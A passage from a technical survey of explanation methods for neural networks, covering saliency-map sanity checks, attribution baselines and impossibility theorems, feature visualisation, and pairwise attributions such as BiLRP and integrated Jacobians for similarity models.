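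Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided back-propagation maps stayed the same even after the last stage, when nothing the network had learned was left. In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible through many stages, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Guided back-propagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

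Multiplying by the input explains part of this, because random numbers multiplied by a picture of a white digit on black still show the digit. The convolutional structure matters too. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a one-layer network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant in flat regions and changes at edges, so even a random filter produces outlines. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

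### Replies to the randomisation test

In the first reply, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps positive and negative values separate.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result was due to the images used. If a picture contains a single object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, as a trained one does, so similar maps from the two networks can both be correct. They placed pictures from two groups of classes side by side and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, guided back-propagation marked both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. These results consist of a few example maps without similarity scores, but they show that guided back-propagation can depend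 on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can give good scores to the wrong maps. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test. They blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 images and measured how far the network's score fell, for three networks. Guided back-propagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

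They gave two reasons. First, the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of similarity between maps, is close to its minimum for two patches of unrelated noise. A method that returned pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score, and gradients of deep networks resemble noise. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the final output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising a layer may barely alter the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

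This second reason is much weaker once every layer is random, which is where Adebayo and colleagues' result for guided back-propagation is most striking. Binder and colleagues accept that maps should depend on the weights, but they object to using the degree of change to rank methods that already meet this requirement.

Recent papers mostly use the test in this limited way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

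Whether a map passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a transformer, the most important tenth of the patches in one kind of map overlapped by only 0.109 before and after randomisation, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure, but smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

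The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports the test on a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. Randomising the final classification layer reduced the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.75 after the same step and 0.81 after the next block was randomised. It fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation reached earlier layers. *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure, since much of the map reflects low-level image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that the failure is less serious, because the layers that kept their trained weights were the ones that detect such structure.

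Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to fix the maps by making the classes compete for each pixel. After randomisation, LRP maps still showed the outline of a bird, but it largely disappeared from the maps made with competition. Random noise also passes this test, so the result needs support from a test that changes the image.

### The choice of baseline

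Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so any pixel that matches the baseline receives zero relevance. With a black baseline, the black ball on a white background again receives none. With a white baseline, the ball can receive relevance but the background can't. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero, but many images meet this condition.

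The method's defenders can reply that every contribution is relative to something and that a baseline at least states the comparison, but the user still has to know which comparison is right. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tried two baselines on several data sets, one that set every feature to its mean and one that set every feature to its minimum. The minimum generally gave better results, but they saw no way to know this in advance without understanding the model.

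### What an attribution cannot tell

Bilodeau and colleagues' main result applies to any baseline. It covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution comes only from its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The result concerns how small changes to a feature affect the output.

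For example, suppose two models each have one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A's score is S = x. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, but a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The attribution can't distinguish them because it depends on the score at the distant baseline. If a model's score rose to 1 and fell back to 0, the feature's attribution would be zero even though the model was highly sensitive to it.

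The theorem states that this is always possible if the class of models is rich enough, which ordinary neural networks are. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution adds nothing.

To test whether attributions are more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They asked whether an attribution could predict which way the output would change, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image data sets.

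The image result covers only ten randomly chosen pixels per image, changed one at a time, and few people use a heat map to predict the effect of a single pixel. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

A defender of integrated gradients can answer that it was meant to divide the difference between two scores among the inputs, not to predict the effect of small changes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) sets out lists of requirements that only this method meets. This defends the method, but not the usual reading of its maps, that changing a bright region would lower the score. The plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs to test larger ones. If a model's output changes only gradually with its input, about 20,000 runs would detect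 an effect from ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features, verified with the proof checker Lean. No ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The copied feature in the discussion of relevance matrices shows why. If one model relies more on the original and another on the copy, a faithful ranking must differ between the two models. A stable ranking must either be wrong for one model or leave the pair unranked. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retraining a network may well move the bright spots in its heat maps.

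### Images that maximise a unit's response

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, reverses the procedure. It fixes the weights and adjusts the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. Simonyan and colleagues started from a uniform image and used the gradient to search for

arg max over x of S(x) − λ‖x‖²

The second term is a regulariser, which penalises extreme pixel values. They maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because the search can also raise the probability by lowering the scores of the other classes.

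With a penalty this weak, the results are barely recognisable patterns in unnatural colours. Later researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, blurred the image between steps, or shifted and rotated it at random so that only patterns that survive small movements remained. Others generated the image with a second network trained to produce natural images. Each of these methods makes the image more realistic by adding information about what images normally look like, so a viewer can't tell which parts come from the unit and which from the regulariser.

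Many units also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in 2020 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If such a unit's strongest response is 10 for a cat and 9 for a car, a successful search for the image that maximises its response will show only the cat. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that even an image generated for a single class combines different aspects of its appearance. Running the search from several starting points can reveal more of the patterns a unit responds to, but may still miss some.

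### Networks built to mislead the visualisation

The search only ever sees synthetic images, and a network may treat these differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that do so on purpose. Let unit F respond to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They trained an extra unit E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. They then combined the three, using a large constant k:

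A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so the first term vanishes and A responds to feathers. During the search E is 0, so the second term vanishes and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in a network's last layer this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without reducing its accuracy.

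Such tampering requires control over the model, so it mainly concerns outside auditors, who might rely on visualisations to inspect a company's network. To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how one network processed visualisations and photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a visualisation were no more similar to those for photographs of its own class than to those for photographs of other classes. They became more similar only in the later layers. A mismatch caused by different colours and textures would be acceptable in the earliest layers, but it extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. The experiment covered one visualisation method and the last-layer units of one network, so newer regularisers might do better.

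Even a perfect search would not solve the whole problem, because it would find only a unit's extremes. For example, a unit might add two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Its maximum is 1, when both pixels are white, and its minimum is 0, when both are black. A unit with the weights reversed has the same extremes. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the other outputs 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes is not enough to tell whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

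This is a worst-case result, and visualisations can still suggest what a unit might detect. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and advise viewing them alongside real images that activate the unit. In the two-pixel example, the gradient would show the difference.

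## How can a deep network's similarity score be traced back to the two inputs?

Most heat maps for convolutional networks, including those from Grad-CAM, start from a class score. A network trained with a contrastive or triplet loss has no class scores, because it outputs only an embedding. One workaround is to add a classifier during training and apply Grad-CAM to it, but the resulting maps explain the classifier rather than the similarity score. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which such maps for a matching pair marked regions that did not correspond to each other.

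Methods that trace a class score back to the pixels can be applied to a similarity score, because it is also computed from the pixels. The simplest methods produce one heat map for each image. Pairwise methods also show which part of one image matched which part of the other.

### Splitting the score by location

Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, extended class activation mapping to pairs of images. Suppose a network produces its embedding by averaging each channel of the last feature map over all locations. Let A_k(u) be the value of channel k at location u in the first image, and A′_k(v) its value at location v in the second. The dot product of the embeddings E and E′ is then

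E · E′ = (1/Z) Σ_u Σ_v Σ_k A_k(u) A′_k(v)

where Z is the number of pairs of locations. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings gives the cosine similarity. Every pair of locations contributes one term, and the terms add up to the whole score. Adding up all the terms that involve location u gives that location's value in the heat map for the first image.

Many networks have a fully connected layer after the averaging, which multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. If P and P′ are the parts of the embeddings that come from the features, and B is the bias, the dot product becomes

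(P + B) · (P′ + B) = P · P′ + P · B + B · P′ + B · B

Only the first term splits into pairs of locations. The next two each depend on one image, and the last depends on neither. For max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel, the method assigns the whole contribution to the location of that value. Zhu and colleagues replace other non-linear layers with a linear approximation, so the decomposition is not exact in those cases.

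They tested the maps on photographs of birds by drawing a box around the brightest region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of their combined area. The maps located 50.6% of the birds without the bias terms and 44.9% with them. Leaving out the bias terms improved localisation but left part of the score unexplained, so localisation is again a poor measure of faithfulness.

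### Why the gradient of a cosine misleads

Applying Grad-CAM directly to the cosine similarity located only 16.7% of the birds. This rose to 48.3% when Zhu and colleagues took the gradient of the dot product instead. The reason is that lengthening an embedding does not change its cosine with another vector, so the gradient ignores changes in that direction. If e and e′ are the embeddings scaled to length 1 and S is their cosine, the gradient with respect to E is

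(e′ − S e) / |E|

For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, and each coordinate contributes 12/25 = 0.48. The gradient with respect to the first embedding is about (0.045, −0.034). Multiplying each component by the matching coordinate of that embedding gives contributions of 0.134 and −0.134, which cancel out, so the second coordinate appears to count against the match. For two identical images, the gradient is zero, so the gradient map is blank even though the similarity is at its maximum.

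Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the lengths as constants, and the contributions they compute add up to the cosine. But these contributions do not predict the effect of removing a feature, because removal also changes the lengths. If we set the second coordinate of both embeddings to zero, the cosine rises to 1 instead of falling to 0.48.

They also asked online workers to compare the maps, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. In more than 60% of the ratings, workers judged the decomposition clearly more reasonable than Grad-CAM on the cosine. Its lead over Grad-CAM on the dot product was smaller, at 41.1% to 25.2%.

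### Weighting the entries that match

Zheng and colleagues used the embedding to construct a new score for Grad-CAM. For a matching pair with embeddings f and f′ of length 1, they give each entry t the weight

w_t = 1 − |f_t − f′_t|

and define the score for the first image as s = Σ w_t f_t. If an entry is 0.80 in one image and 0.78 in the other, its weight is 0.98. For a pair from different classes, the weight is the difference |f_t − f′_t| itself. For a triplet, they multiply the two kinds of weight, which favours entries that are close for the matching pair and far apart for the other pair.

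However, s differs from the score the model computes. In an embedding of 512 numbers with length 1, a typical entry is only about 0.04. Nearly all the weights for a matching pair are then close to 1, so s is almost the plain sum of the entries, regardless of which image the first one is compared with.

Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, applied a similar idea to the channels of the last feature map. Let d_n be the difference between the two images' average values for channel n, out of N channels. The channel's weight is

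ω_n = (Σ_m d_m² − d_n²) / ((N − 1) Σ_m d_m²)

so the channels that differ least get the largest weights. The method rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted channels to make the map. It works with Euclidean distance as well as cosine similarity.

With cosine similarity, it located 69.1% of the birds, compared with 58.8% for activation decomposition and 60.3% for the best other method. Some of the difference between the methods may come from the brightness threshold, which Liao and colleagues set to 0.2 for all maps. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 on a different network, the accuracy of activation decomposition rose from 19.8% to 50.6%.

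A channel can match closely without contributing to the similarity. Suppose the two embeddings above had a third channel that is zero in both, making them (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0). After scaling to length 1, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.04 and 0, and the rescaled weights are 0, 0 and 1. The first two channels produce the entire cosine of 0.96 but get no weight. If the third channel is an average of non-negative activations, it must be zero at every location, so the map is blank. Liao and colleagues argue that the weight increases with a channel's contribution to the cosine, but this is guaranteed only when comparing channels whose two values have the same sum of squares. Real networks have hundreds of channels and will rarely produce a case this extreme.

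### Shapley values for search results

Another approach is to hide parts of an image and measure the change in similarity. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, did this with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a joint profit fairly. For a query x, a retrieved image y and a set S of visible parts, let

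v(S) = similarity of x to y when only the parts in S are visible

The Shapley value of a part is the average change in v when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. Suppose an image contains two logos and either is enough to raise the similarity from 0 to 1. Hiding either logo alone has no effect, so both would seem irrelevant. But each logo has a Shapley value of 0.5, because it is added before the other in half of the orders.

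For a network with average pooling and a plain dot product, the Shapley values of the feature-map locations equal the values in Zhu and colleagues' heat map if hidden locations are set to zero. This equality doesn't hold for cosine similarity, and the Shapley values have to be estimated by running the network many times with different parts hidden.

The explanation depends on what replaces the hidden parts. When Hamilton and colleagues compared two photographs of guitar players without a background image, the map highlighted the guitar. When they used the second-best search result, a picture of a guitar, as the background, the map highlighted the player. The second map explains why the first result ranked above the picture of the guitar, which is often what search engine users want to know.

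They then blurred the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the similarity in four networks. The effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 for one version of the Shapley method, which hides squares of pixels, and from 0.07 to 0.21 for activation decomposition. It was smallest in every network for Zheng and colleagues' maps, at 0.04 to 0.13. The test favours Shapley methods to some extent because they also work by altering parts of the image, and it has the same problem with unfamiliar images as the deletion test. A faster method, which applies integrated gradients to the feature map, had an effect of 0.11 to 0.25 with about 100 evaluations of the network.

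### A metric designed for decomposition

*Attributable Visual Similarity Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) changes the model to make its score easier to divide into parts. The network produces an embedding of 512 numbers at each of three depths. A "node" is the squared difference between the two images' embeddings in one entry, and the overall distance is a weighted sum of nodes.

The weights depend on how reliable each node is for the pair. The model considers a node unreliable if its heat maps do not focus clearly on particular regions, and partly replaces it with related nodes from the layer below. For example, suppose a top-level node has a difference of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.75, and two equally related lower nodes have differences of 0.4 and 0.8. The corrected value is

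0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.30

The top node contributes 0.15 of this and the lower nodes contribute 0.05 and 0.10. Repeating this for every node divides the whole distance exactly.

The design also improved retrieval. On photographs of cars, the first result was correct for 91.5% of queries, compared with 87.7% for the same training loss without the new design. Most of this gain came from using several depths, since joining the three embeddings into one was enough to reach 90.6%.

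Dividing the score exactly among nodes does not show what each node represents. Zhang and colleagues found that most node heat maps focused on specific parts of the image, but some were unrecognisable. Several nodes responded to the wheels of cars, so the contribution of "wheels" is spread over several terms. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

### Why two heat maps are not enough

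All of these heat maps omit the links between the two inputs. To see what is missing, consider a linear encoder that turns an input x into Wx, with

W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], x = (1, 2) and x′ = (2, 0)

The embeddings are (3, 2) and (2, 0), and their dot product is 6. It splits into terms for pairs of features, one from each input:

contribution of (i, i′) = (WᵀW)_ii′ · x_i · x′_i′

Here WᵀW is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], the same kind of matrix as Λ in a linear metric. Feature 1 of x and feature 1 of x′ contribute 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. Feature 2 of x and feature 1 of x′ contribute 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The other two pairs contribute nothing because feature 2 of x′ is zero. A heat map for x would show the values 2 and 4, and one for x′ would show 6 and 0. Neither map shows that the largest contribution comes from pairing feature 2 of x with feature 1 of x′.

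Two different comparisons can produce the same pair of maps. If the match between the eyes in two photographs contributes 3 to the similarity score, and the match between the mouths contributes another 3, both maps show 3 for the eyes and 3 for the mouth. The maps would be identical if the eyes in each photograph had instead matched the mouth in the other, with the same contributions.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these links carry useful information. They compared street-level panoramas with randomly rotated aerial photographs of the same places and tried to recover the rotation from the explanations. With two separate heat maps, they took the brightest point on each map, but these points could lie on different objects. With pairwise contributions, they took the brightest point on the panorama's map and then the point in the aerial photograph most strongly linked to it. In one example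 with a true rotation of 30°, the separate maps gave 211.9° and the pairwise method gave 31.9°.

Over 8,884 pairs, the pairwise method came within 3.5° of the correct angle more than 16% of the time, compared with less than 12% for the separate maps. Both methods were often off by 180° because they tended to focus on roads, which look alike in both directions.

### Hessian × Product

Activation decomposition starts from the last feature map, where each location can depend on a large part of the image. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, traced the score back to pairs of input features. They considered similarity scores of the form

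y = φ(x) · φ(x′)

where φ is a network of ReLUs that outputs h numbers. If the network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and near almost any input the network is linear. Its output is then φ(x) = J(x)x, where the Jacobian J(x) is a table with the gradient of each output as a row. Substituting this into the dot product gives

y = Σ_i Σ_i′ x_i x′_i′ [J(x)ᵀ J(x′)]_ii′

This is the calculation from the linear example, with a Jacobian for each input in place of W. The term in square brackets is a second derivative of y, which measures how much changing x′_i′ alters the effect of x_i. A table of second derivatives is called a Hessian, so Eberle and colleagues named the method Hessian × Product.

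We can compute the explanation from gradient × input maps without working out the Hessian. For each of the h outputs, we calculate one map for x and one for x′, then multiply every value in the first by every value in the second. The resulting table is the outer product (⊗) of the two maps. Adding the h tables gives the explanation. In the linear example, the maps for the first output are (1, 2) and (2, 0), and their products are 2, 0, 4 and 0. The second output adds nothing because its map for x′ is (0, 0).

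The method multiplies gradients, so their noise also carries over into its results, and an error in either map affects a whole row or column of the table.

### BiLRP

BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues developed to reduce this noise, replaces gradient × input with LRP:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x′)

Here φ_m is the m-th output of the network. The formula comes from passing relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below. Storing a value for every pair would be impractical in a large network, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. But tracing each output separately and combining the maps at the end provably gives exactly the same result.

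In most layers BiLRP uses the γ rule, which favours positive weights. In the earlier LRP example, with weights of 3 and −2, the input (2, 1) gave an output of 4. A second input, (1, 1), gives an output of 1, so the similarity of the two is 4. With γ = 0, LRP gives the maps (6, −2) and (3, −2), and the outer product is

[[18, −12], [−6, 4]]

With γ = 1, the maps become (4.8, −0.8) and (1.5, −0.5), and the outer product is

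[[7.2, −2.4], [−1.2, 0.4]]

Both tables add up to 4, but the positive and negative entries in the second are smaller and cancel less. With γ = 0, BiLRP is identical to Hessian × Product.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the contributions add up to the similarity score if the network has no biases, a property they call conservation. If a neuron's output of 3 includes a bias of 1, its inputs produced only 2. The remaining 1 must either be missing from the table or be assigned to features that did not produce it.

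The two tables above show that conservation does not guarantee a correct table. For this linear model, the table with γ = 0 gives the actual product terms, and a positive γ reduces cancellation but moves the explanation away from those terms. This trade-off may be worthwhile in deep networks because their gradients are noisy, but users have to choose γ. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, Eberle and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in the early layers and reduced it in steps to 0 in the last layers. They used a separate rule for the pixels.

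### Computing and displaying the pairs

BiLRP needs two LRP maps for every number in the embedding. Eberle and colleagues took the dot product of VGG-16's last feature maps, which contain 4 × 4 × 512 = 8,192 numbers for a 128 × 128 pixel image, so an explanation would require 16,384 maps. They therefore added a layer that randomly projects these numbers onto 100 dimensions. This reduced the total to 200 maps, and they found the explanations detailed enough.

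A random projection preserves dot products only approximately. For a standard projection to 100 dimensions, a typical error is at least a tenth of the product of the two vectors' lengths. The error matters little for two nearly identical images, but for a pair with low similarity it can be as large as the score itself. BiLRP explains the score after projection, which may differ noticeably from the original.

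The output is also hard to display because two images of 128 × 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues added up the contributions within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks. They then removed the pairs with the weakest contributions, capped the strongest contributions, and drew the remaining pairs as lines between the images, red for positive contributions and blue for negative.

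The opacity of each line depends on its contribution raised to a chosen power. A higher power makes the picture clearer by leaving fewer lines visible, but it can hide many small contributions that together account for much of the score. The model may therefore have relied on many matches even when the picture shows only a few lines.

### A benchmark with known answers

Eberle and colleagues tested the methods on a task they constructed so that the correct contributions were known. The inputs were two random sequences of six digits, and the similarity was the number of matches between them. The correct explanation is a 6 × 6 table that marks the matching digits.

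They represented each digit by ten non-negative numbers and made the codes for different digits partly alike to keep the task from being too easy. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 numbers learned to reproduce the count almost perfectly. They measured the cosine similarity between each method's table and the correct one, averaged over many examples.

A baseline that multiplied the input values and squared the result did poorly, as expected, because it makes no use of the model. Squaring the second derivatives was no better. Hessian × Product was much more accurate but produced some negative contributions that were absent from the correct table. BiLRP with γ = 0.09, the best value tested, reduced these considerably and had the highest score.

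This supports BiLRP over Hessian × Product, with some reservations. The network is much smaller than VGG-16, and γ could be chosen using the correct table, which is unavailable in practice. Eberle and colleagues also assumed that the network and the counting rule must have the same explanation because they give the same outputs. However, the duplicated neuron example showed that LRP with a positive γ can give different explanations for networks with the same outputs. Finally, the network learned the count only for inputs made of digit codes, but its gradients also depend on how it behaves between those inputs. Some of the negative contributions in Hessian × Product may therefore accurately describe the network, even though the counting rule has no corresponding contributions.

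### Integrated Jacobians for text

In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) extended integrated gradients to pairs of sentences. Their encoder e turns a sentence into an embedding, and the similarity of sentences a and b is e(a) · e(b). Their baseline input r is made of padding tokens, which are meaningless filler.

For each entry k of the embedding, integrated gradients divides the difference from the reference among the input features:

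e_k(a) − e_k(r) = Σ_i (a − r)_i J_ki(a)

Here J_ki(a) is the average gradient of entry k with respect to feature i along the straight line from r to a. The averages form a table, the integrated Jacobian. Multiplying the expressions for the two sentences and adding over k gives the contribution of feature i in a and feature j in b:

A_ij = (a − r)_i · Σ_k J_ki(a) J_kj(b) · (b − r)_j

As in BiLRP, the result is a sum of outer products, but here the products are of integrated-gradient maps. Each token (a word or word fragment) has hundreds of features, and summing their contributions gives one value for each pair of tokens.

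The contributions add up to [e(a) − e(r)] · [e(b) − e(r)], which equals the similarity score only if the reference r has an embedding of zero. Möller and colleagues ensured this by subtracting e(r) from every embedding. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the scores, and the model then needs further training, so this exact version cannot explain an existing model without modifying it.

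Adjusting the models to allow exact explanations reduced their agreement with human similarity ratings of sentence pairs. For the best model, the rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859 when both the original and adjusted versions used cosine similarity. But the method explains the dot product, and with the dot product the adjusted model reached only 0.826. The drop in correlation for an exact explanation is therefore closer to 0.05 than to 0.02.

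The average along the path also needs enough steps to be accurate. For contributions traced back to layer 9 of this model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not started to shrink after 2,500. The method is therefore most practical for later layers. In those layers, a token's vector already contains information from the surrounding words, so a strong link between two tokens may partly reflect their neighbours.

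The choice of layer also affects the explanation. In one example, Möller and colleagues traced the score to an intermediate layer and found that the word "poorly" reduced the similarity. This effect was missing at the output layer, where 95% of contributions were positive.

Selecting only the strongest contributions is risky here too. In 1,000 test pairs, the top 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all contributions to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

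### Images and captions

The method also applies to models such as CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text and scores how well a caption fits a picture. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) uses a black image and a sequence of padding tokens as references. The derivation requires only that the two encoders work separately and are differentiable, so each encoder can include the step that scales its embedding to length 1. Including this step avoids the cancellation that affects a single gradient of the cosine.

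They did not adjust or retrain the model. If a is the image, b the caption, r_a and r_b the references and f the similarity score, the contributions add up to

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

This is close to the score f(a, b) only if the other three terms are close to zero. Suppose the score is 0.30, and the similarity is 0.15 between the black image and the caption, 0.12 between the image and the padding, and 0.10 between the two references. The contributions add up to 0.13, less than half of the score. Computing the three reference scores is a quick way to check for this problem before interpreting the explanation.

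The full table covers about 1.5 billion pairs of features for an image with 14 × 14 patches of 768 features each and a caption with 20 tokens of 512 features each. Moeller and colleagues sum the table's values over the features within each patch and token, which leaves 3,920 values, one for each pair of patch and token. A user can select a phrase in the caption and see a heat map of the image regions linked to it, or select a region and see the linked words. The same method can explain the similarity of two images or two captions when one encoder processes both.

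An earlier method, InteractionLIME, fits a simpler model to CLIP's scores around a given image and caption and uses that model to identify the links between them. Moeller and colleagues object that it explains the approximation instead of CLIP and requires extra optimisation. Their own method, integrated Jacobians, needs a backward pass for every entry of both embeddings, as does BiLRP (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). With 512 entries in each embedding, this means 1,024 passes, and integrated Jacobians repeat the calculation at every step along the path.

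### How much the choice of method matters

Hessian × Product, BiLRP with γ = 0 and integrated Jacobians produce the same table if the encoder is linear and all references are zero. In the example with W, each gives 2 and 4 for the two active pairs. Hamilton and colleagues used a pairwise version of the Shapley value to measure how much two parts contribute together beyond their separate effects, and it gives the same values here. The methods give different results on deep networks because they handle non-linear layers differently and use different references.

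Hamilton and colleagues tested several pairwise methods on photographs. They selected an object in the query, used each method's explanation to find the matching object in the retrieved image, and covered everything else. If the explanation found the right object, the similarity should stay high. In a standard 50-layer network, all the methods scored between 0.74 and 0.77. In the other three networks, the best and worst scores differed by at most 0.06. The test only requires an explanation to find a whole object, so two methods can both pass while attributing the similarity to different parts of that object.

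Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommend treating different methods' results as independent evidence. Agreement between BiLRP and integrated Jacobians is not fully independent evidence, however, because both methods multiply separate attributions for the two inputs. Covering the linked regions in both images and recomputing the score is a check that does not rely on that multiplication.

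## What have such explanations revealed about learned similarity?

Researchers have used these explanations mainly to look for Clever Hans effects, in which a model gives the right output because of an irrelevant cue. The name comes from an early 20th-century German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

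A learned metric can rely on an irrelevant feature without making any visible errors. If two scans of the same disease both carry a typed label, the metric may correctly rate them as similar because of the label. This will count as a success on a benchmark based only on the scores.

### What the last layer of VGG-16 compares

Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of image regions, to VGG-16's features for ordinary photographs. Two birds matched by their eyes, as one might expect, but a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head. Two pictures of large animals were similar because of a small white calf in one of them, and the two cats in a pair of cluttered scenes did not match.

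They then examined how well the similarity transfers to faces and to illustrations from old astronomy books. For each data set, they explained the similarity between a test image and its closest training image. In the last layer, number 31, the score came from the eyes or nose of a face, or from a few lines of an illustration. At layer 17, it came from a much wider range of features. This suggested that the last layer had discarded details needed to tell faces apart. To check, they trained a linear classifier on the features from each of five layers and measured its accuracy on held-out images:

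| Data set | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Facial Images | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Astronomy illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The classifier results confirmed on whole data sets what single pairs had suggested, although the drop for the illustrations was small. The results do not establish why performance dropped. Eberle and colleagues attribute the drop to the top layers being too specialised for VGG-16's original task, but the loss of spatial detail could also explain it. The faces were only 64 pixels wide, and the network halves the grid five times, so layer 31 has 2 × 2 locations, compared with 8 × 8 at layer 17. Repeating the test with larger images would help to separate the two explanations.

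### Invariance and the corner flag

A useful metric should recognise an object after it has moved or turned. Eberle and colleagues measured this invariance with videos of athletes:

Inv = (average similarity of nearby frames) / (average similarity of all pairs of frames)

The score is the average similarity between nearby frames, which come from the same video and are at most five frames apart, divided by the average similarity over all pairs. In VGG-16, it rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, so the last layer seemed to be the best at recognising a moving athlete.

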